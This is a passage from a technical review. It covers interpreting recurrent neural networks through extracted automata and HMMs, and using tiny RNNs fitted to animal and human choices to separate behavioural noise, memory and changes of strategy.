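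Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replied that even meaningful clusters need not come from training. When a network starts with small weights, the state update for each symbol multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most some constant $C<1$. If two histories share their last $r$ symbols, their hidden states in a network with $N$ sigmoid units are at most $C^r\sqrt N$ apart. Clusters in an untrained network therefore group histories by their most recent symbols, which is already useful for prediction.

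They tested this by clustering the hidden states of networks with 16 units and counting which symbol followed each cluster. They kept the network's own update and replaced only its readout, so their method doesn't reduce the dynamics to a finite machine. The table gives the average surprise per symbol, in units where random guessing among the four symbols scores 1:

| Data | Best Markov model with variable memory | Clusters before training | Clusters after training |
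|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic laser | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Nested symbols | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

Most of the predictive success on the laser data required no training. Training improved prediction much more clearly on the nested symbols, which require a longer memory. Anyone who extracts a machine from a trained network should therefore also extract one from an untrained copy for comparison.

Other replies change how the states arise. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted states from the network's behavior, without regard to its topology or weights. Das and Mozer built clustering into training, assuming that the true state is discrete and that inaccurate weights have added noise to it. That assumption does not suit a noise-driven generator, because its noise causes the switches.

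Kolen's argument from chaos is weaker for predictors that forget, because hidden states that start close together stay close. His argument about the observer applies more widely, because the researcher also chooses the tolerance in a query method. An extracted state is more credible if it still appears when the researcher changes the tolerance or the number of clusters.

### Combining networks with HMMs

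A researcher can also fit an HMM to the hidden states instead of counting moves between fixed clusters. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, did this with LSTMs that predicted text one character at a time. On Shakespeare, a 20-state HMM fitted to the LSTM's hidden states had an average log-likelihood of −2.74 per character, while one trained directly on the text reached −2.50. On newspaper text, the figures were −2.58 and −2.28. The HMM fitted to the hidden states probably did worse because its latent states captured the overall shape of the LSTM's activity, including parts that matter little for prediction.

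They also built hybrids that predict the next character from both an HMM's state probabilities and an LSTM's hidden state. Adding a 10-state HMM to an LSTM with five units improved the log-likelihood on Shakespeare from −2.41 to −2.30, though larger LSTMs benefited less. The two parts learned partly different features. For instance, the HMM picked out some vowels, which the LSTM did not. A hybrid can be easier to interpret than a plain LSTM, but it is a new model, so it does not explain an already trained network.

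### What a machine omits, and the problem with generators

An extracted machine doesn't show which neurons and weights compute the network's predictions. Query methods would return the same machine for any two networks with identical predictions, even if one relied on six kick neurons and the other spread the task over all its units. Researchers therefore can't use the machine to predict the effect of silencing a neuron. Clusters of hidden states do show which patterns of activity correspond to each state of the machine, so they can suggest where to intervene.

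A noise-driven generator has a more basic problem: it reads no symbols, so a researcher cannot give it a prefix. Treating the noise as its input would create too many "symbols" to work with, about $10^{30}$ at each step even if each of 100 noise inputs were reduced to its sign. A researcher could instead run the generator and record what comes next each time it happens to produce the prefix. In the running example, estimating the probability that the next symbol is a 1 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 190,000 steps for the prefix 12 and about three billion for 1222.

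Using the network's symbol probabilities is more efficient. The probability of a next symbol given a prefix is the likelihood of the prefix with that symbol added, divided by the likelihood of the prefix alone. A particle filter estimates this ratio by running many copies of the generator with different noise. At each step, it duplicates the copies that gave the prefix's next symbol a high probability and drops those that gave it a low one. The duplicates then continue with fresh noise. This works because the generator never receives its own symbols as input. The estimates contain sampling error, which the tolerance would have to exceed.

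An HMM summarizes a generator more naturally than a PDFA does, because the noise moves the hidden state regardless of which symbol the readout draws. A researcher could treat the slow regions that Torre and colleagues found as latent states, count the moves between them and average the symbol probabilities within each. This would give a transition matrix and an emission matrix to compare directly with the target's. The researcher could then test whether the regions behave like the states of a Markov chain by checking whether the counts also predict where the activity is 20 steps later.

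## Networks fitted to the choices of animals and people

When a network learns to imitate an HMM, a researcher can calculate the correct beliefs and the lowest possible loss, but nobody can do this for a real animal. If a network predicts 70% of a mouse's choices, the other 30% may come from noise in the mouse's brain or from a pattern the network did not learn.

### Fitting a network to choices and rewards

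In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options that give rewards with different probabilities. In reversal learning, the better option becomes the worse one without warning. Most researchers who used RNNs to study such decisions trained them to do the task well. *Models that learn how humans learn* instead trained an RNN to behave like its human subjects, even when that meant doing the task badly.

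Before trial $t$, the network has received the choices $a$ and rewards $r$ of all earlier trials. The logit $L$ is its score for A minus its score for B, and the softmax turns it into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$ for A. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log p(a_t\mid a_1,r_1,\dots,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}).$$

This is the loss of a next-symbol predictor with rewards added to the input. To simulate the animal after fitting, a program samples choices from the network and feeds them back with the rewards they earn. The hidden state is a fixed function of past choices and rewards, so any randomness in the animal that those events don't predict has to come from the random sampling of choices.

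### Networks of one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted very small networks to eight datasets from monkeys, rats, mice and people, covering six tasks. They used GRUs, which update the hidden state by

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot n_t+z_t\odot h_{t-1}.$$

Here $n_t$ is a proposed new value, and the gate $z_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value remains. Both depend on the latest choice and reward and on the old state, so even a single unit can learn quickly in one situation and slowly in another. For one-unit networks fitted to animals' choices, Ji-An and colleagues used a separate set of weights for each combination of inputs.

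They compared these networks with more than 30 standard models of the animal tasks. Most are reinforcement learning (RL) models, in which the animal keeps a value for each option and moves it towards the rewards it receives. Others are Bayesian and calculate the probability that each option is currently the better one. The networks predicted held-out choices better than every standard model with the same number of dynamical variables (quantities that change from trial to trial). Networks with two units gave the best predictions for monkeys in reversal learning. Networks with four units were best for 17 mice in a harder task, in which each choice led by chance to one of two further states, and both the rewards and the links between choices and states could reverse.

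A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the standard models have two to ten. To keep the comparison fair, Ji-An and colleagues used separate trials for fitting the weights, choosing the training settings and testing the result. When they simulated agents that followed a standard model, the networks predicted the agents' choices as well as that model did, which is good evidence that the extra parameters did not cause overfitting. They acknowledge that some of the improvements on real data were small.

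The networks outperformed the standard models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, and the human datasets had 150 to 200. For these datasets, Ji-An and colleagues first trained a larger network on everyone's data, with an input that identified the person. They then trained a small network for each individual to match the larger network's probabilities, which are more informative than the recorded choices because they also indicate how strong each preference was. In one representative mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. Networks with 5 to 20 units predicted people best. However, the small network will lack any personal habit that the larger one fails to capture.

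### A logit-change plot in numbers

The state of a one-unit network corresponds to a single logit. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in the logit, $\Delta L$, against its current value, with one curve for each combination of choice and reward. A curve crosses zero at a fixed point, the preference that the animal would settle on if the same choice and outcome repeated forever. Each input has its own fixed points, as in a network that reads symbols.

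A simple RL model shows how to read such a plot. Suppose the values of A and B are always opposite, $Q_A=-Q_B$, so that $L=2\beta Q_A$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly values influence choices. After the animal chooses A, the model adds $\alpha(r-Q_A)$ to $Q_A$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The logit therefore changes by

$$\Delta L=\alpha(2\beta r-L).$$

With $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=1.5$, the curve for a rewarded choice of A is the straight line $0.3(3-L)$, which crosses zero at $L=3$. The curve for an unrewarded choice of A is $-0.3L$, which crosses zero at $L=0$, where the animal is indifferent. At $L=-2$, the animal chooses A on 12% of trials. If it chooses A and is rewarded, the logit $L$ rises by 1.5 and the probability of choosing A rises to 38%.

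In the Bayesian model, $L=\beta(2b-1)$, where $b$ is the probability that A is currently better. Suppose the better option pays off 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. A reward for A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 7/3, and a failure multiplies them by 3/7. The model next allows for a 5% chance of reversal. With $\beta$ at about 3.6, its fixed point for a rewarded A is also 3. The table gives $\Delta L$ for both models after a choice of A:

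| Current logit | Probability of A | RL, rewarded | RL, unrewarded | Bayesian, rewarded | Bayesian, unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | +1.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |
| −2 | 12% | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 50% | +0.9 | 0 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

Repeated failures with A lead to indifference in the RL model but to a strong preference for B in the Bayesian model, which treats a failure with A the same as a reward for B. The models also respond differently to surprising rewards. A reward for A changes the RL model most at a logit of −3, but it changes the Bayesian model less at −3 than at −2 because the belief in B is already strong.

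A fixed point is stable if the slope of the curve there is between −2 and 0. The RL slope is −0.3, so a deviation from the fixed point shrinks by 30% per trial.

The one-unit network fitted to one monkey looked more like the RL model. Unrewarded choices moved it towards indifference, and unexpected rewards caused large changes. But its curves were bent, so its effective learning rate, $-\Delta L/(L-L^*)$, depended on the current preference. (In the table, this rate is always 0.3 for the RL model, but for a rewarded A in the Bayesian model it rises from 0.15 at $L=-3$ to 0.43 at $L=0$.) Rewards for one option also produced a stronger final preference than rewards for the other. At extreme logits, the effect of an unrewarded choice depended on which option the monkey had chosen, in a way that none of the standard models reproduced.

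The plot is least reliable at these extremes. An animal with a logit of 3 chooses B on about one trial in twenty, so few trials determine the curves for B there. Ji-An and colleagues therefore tested the new features separately, for example by training another network to recognise them in simulated choices and then applying it to the real choices.

With two units, an arrow for each state replaces the curve. In the monkey's two-unit network, the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero:

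$$Q(\text{chosen})\leftarrow Q(\text{chosen})+\alpha_0\bigl[Q(\text{other})-Q(\text{chosen})\bigr].$$

An RL model with this rule did nearly as well as the two-unit network, so the network had led to a simple equation that people can understand without it. In tasks where a choice usually leads to one state but occasionally to another, several rats and mice became indifferent between the choices when a reward followed the unusual outcome. Animals that showed this effect more strongly tended to do better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62.

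### Three sources of apparent randomness

These plots describe how preferences change, but they don't explain why an animal with a given preference chooses A on one trial and B on the next. Consider three animals that each choose the better option 80% of the time:

- The first makes a fresh random draw on every trial.
- The second follows a fixed rule and chooses the worse option on every fifth trial.
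- The third has long periods of concentration, 60% of all trials, in which it always chooses the better option. The rest of the time it chooses at random.

A softmax model without memory fits all three animals with the same logit (1.39 in favour of the better option) and the same loss (0.50 nats per choice). The lowest possible loss is 0.50 for the first animal and zero for the second. For the third, it would be 0.28 if the model always had the correct strategy. The fitted logit combines real noise, unmodelled memory and changes of strategy.

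A recurrent network can separate the first animal from the other two because using the history lowers its loss. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, turned this into a test. If an RNN predicts a person's choices much better than a standard model does, the standard model is probably wrong for that person. If it predicts no better, the remaining errors are probably noise. They simulated 100 agents from each of three models, and the RNN's predictions were second only to those of the true model. Comparing a standard model with the RNN correctly identified whether an agent followed the standard model in about 86% of cases, compared with 70% when they used logistic regression instead of the RNN.

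Ger and colleagues then studied 54 people. A standard model predicted choices less well for the participants with low IQ scores. Using the RNN, the researchers found no sign that the model was wrong more often for this group, so they provisionally concluded that these participants chose more noisily. The number of training rounds the RNN needed to reach its best performance on held-out choices also supported this conclusion. This number is lower for noisy data because the RNN soon starts to fit the noise.

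Both measures depend on the RNN finding whatever structure exists. With limited data it may miss some, especially slow changes, so its remaining loss will tend to overestimate the noise. Ji-An and colleagues cut the animal sessions into blocks of about 150 trials, and they warn that variables with very long timescales may lead to underestimating the number of dimensions in behaviour. The remaining noise may also be useful. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* (2016) notes that unpredictability can help against an opponent or when exploring, and that animals and people can learn how unpredictable to be.

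### Models with discrete strategies

A more direct way to detect changes of strategy is to use an HMM whose latent states are strategies. Each state has its own rule for turning the current situation into choice probabilities. Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, used the rule

$$p(\text{right}\mid x_t,\,z_t=k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-w_k\cdot x_t)},$$

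where $x_t$ holds the stimulus, the previous choice and similar information, and the weights $w_k$ belong to strategy $k$. The chance of switching from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$ also depends on recent events $u_t$:

$$p(z_t=j\mid z_{t-1}=i,\,u_t)\propto\exp(B_{ij}+v_j\cdot u_t).$$

An ordinary HMM has only the constants $B_{ij}$, so it treats the timing of every switch as chance.

They fitted this model to 37 mice that had to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right of a screen. The pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of trials, then on the other side 80% of the time for the next block. Four strategies described the choices well. In two of them the mice paid close attention to the pattern, with a slight bias to the left or the right. In the other two they mostly chose one side regardless of the pattern. They still earned many rewards this way,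 because they tended to favour the side where the pattern was more common.

Models with two or more strategies predicted held-out sessions better when recent events could influence the switches between strategies. Past choices and patterns helped predict switches between left and right biases, and a high recent rate of reward predicted a loss of attention, perhaps because the mice were no longer thirsty. Some switches that an ordinary HMM would treat as random were therefore partly predictable. Each strategy still draws choices from its own softmax, so some variation remains unexplained.

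Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, found strategy changes even in a task with almost no uncertainty. One of two movements always earned a reward, and the rewarded movement changed after each block of 15 to 25 trials or more. An animal that switched after each failure would be right on at least 93% of trials, but the 21 mice averaged 62% after a month of training. Le and colleagues fitted one average curve to each mouse's accuracy after a reversal and simulated an animal that always followed that curve. In 20 of the 21 mice, real performance varied more from block to block than the simulated performance did. Using an HMM to assign a strategy to each block, they identified between two and six strategies per mouse, some resembling gradual RL and others resembling inference about which movement was currently rewarded.

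The extra variation alone is weaker evidence for several strategies than it seems, because a single RL strategy would probably also vary more than the simulation. The simulated animal drew each choice independently from a fixed curve, while an animal using RL learns from its own random choices, so an unlucky start can affect the rest of a block.

Strategies may also change gradually. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) assumes that people switch abruptly between an "engaged" state, in which they learn from rewards, and a "lapsed" state, in which they do not. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* (Ger, Nachmani and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an RNN on simulated RL agents to estimate parameters that can change from trial to trial. An HMM fitted to the choices of an animal whose attention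 slowly fades could divide the decline into several states, just as clustering can divide a continuous cloud of network activity. Mohammadi and colleagues preferred four states to five partly because four were easier to interpret, so the data alone did not determine the number of strategies.

### Noise in the hidden state

An animal's memory may also be noisy. Its valuation of an option could drift between trials, for example, and affect many later choices. An RNN can represent this if noise enters its hidden state, but the likelihood is then an average over all possible values of the noise. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* estimates this average for recordings of neural activity by combining a low-rank network with a particle filter. The filter keeps many copies of the hidden state, called particles, and moves each one using both the network's prediction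 and the new recording. It then weights each particle by how well it fits the recording, with a correction because the recording was also used to move the particle.

The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood. Training adjusts the network to increase the average logarithm of this estimate, which is a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

A noisy network with three hidden dimensions reproduced the statistics of one minute of human brain waves, recorded from 64 electrodes, as well as an earlier deterministic network with 16. Pals and colleagues suggest that simple dynamics with noise describe this recording better than complicated chaos. Mistaking noise for deterministic structure can therefore make a system look more complex than it is. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the correct amount of noise unless it used too few particles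 or ignored the newest measurement when moving them.

In one test network, their exact search for the noise-free fixed points of low-rank networks found all 17, while SCYFI generally missed some when given the same number of matrix inversions. Noise can still make the network linger away from these points, as it does in the generators of Torre and colleagues. The method requires the noise to stay within the same few dimensions as the recurrent activity, so it can't represent independent noise in every unit. FINDR, a related method, also extracts low-dimensional noisy dynamics from neural recordings.

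These tests used neural signals, but the method allows other formulas for the observations. With a softmax, it could in principle fit a noise-driven network to choices. However, a choice between two options provides at most one bit per trial, so separating noise in the memory from noise in the choice would probably require very many trials.

### Comparison with the prefrontal cortex

Researchers can use neural recordings to test whether a network that behaves like an animal also resembles the animal's brain. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex*, compared 40 RNNs with recordings from two monkeys. Each session had 573 to 1,023 neurons from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions. The better option gave a reward 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and these probabilities swapped once near the middle of each block of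 trials.

In both the monkeys and the networks, Kim and colleagues found a direction in the space of activity that tracked the probability of a reversal having occurred. Activity along this direction usually rose after a failure and fell after a reward, adding up evidence over many trials as a line attractor would. It was steady at the start of a trial but began to move when the monkey had to choose, which an ordinary line attractor does not explain. In the monkeys, the steady value predicted the rest of the trial's path with an average error of 13% of its size. This prediction was better than one from a shuffled starting value in 86% of trials. Different estimates of the reversal probability therefore remained distinguishable while the activity moved.

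Kim and colleagues used the networks for an experiment they did not do in the monkeys. Pushing the networks' activity towards a lower probability of reversal made them switch choices later, and pushing it the other way on the trials before the usual switch made them switch earlier. Pushes in random directions had much weaker effects. In the monkeys, natural fluctuations in the reversal signal were correlated with fluctuations in the choice signal, but this does not show that one causes the other.

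The resemblance partly reflects how Kim and colleagues trained the networks. They trained them to switch choices abruptly a few trials after a Bayesian model detected a reversal, rather than fitting them to the monkeys' choices. The steady period before each choice was clear only in networks also trained to keep their output at zero during that time. Ji-An and colleagues studied two monkeys on a task with the same reward probabilities and a single reversal per block, and the results from their one-unit networks supported RL over the Bayesian model. Networks fitted to each monkey's choices would be a better basis for comparison with its neurons.

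Nobody has yet published a detailed comparison of this kind for noise-driven generators and the mechanism that Torre and colleagues propose. They write in one sentence that the same core mechanism seems to apply in preliminary analyses of natural animal behaviour, but they give no data. They also point out that their HMMs had symmetric transitions and few symbols, while natural behaviour is often less regular. A researcher could test the mechanism by fitting a generator to an animal's sequence of actions and checking its dwell times on held-out data. Even a close match would not show whether the animal's brain uses similar dynamics, because a next-symbol predictor that samples its own actions could produce the same sequences. Neural recordings made just before the animal changes its behaviour could help, since the mechanism predicts a slow build-up of activity followed by a fast switch.
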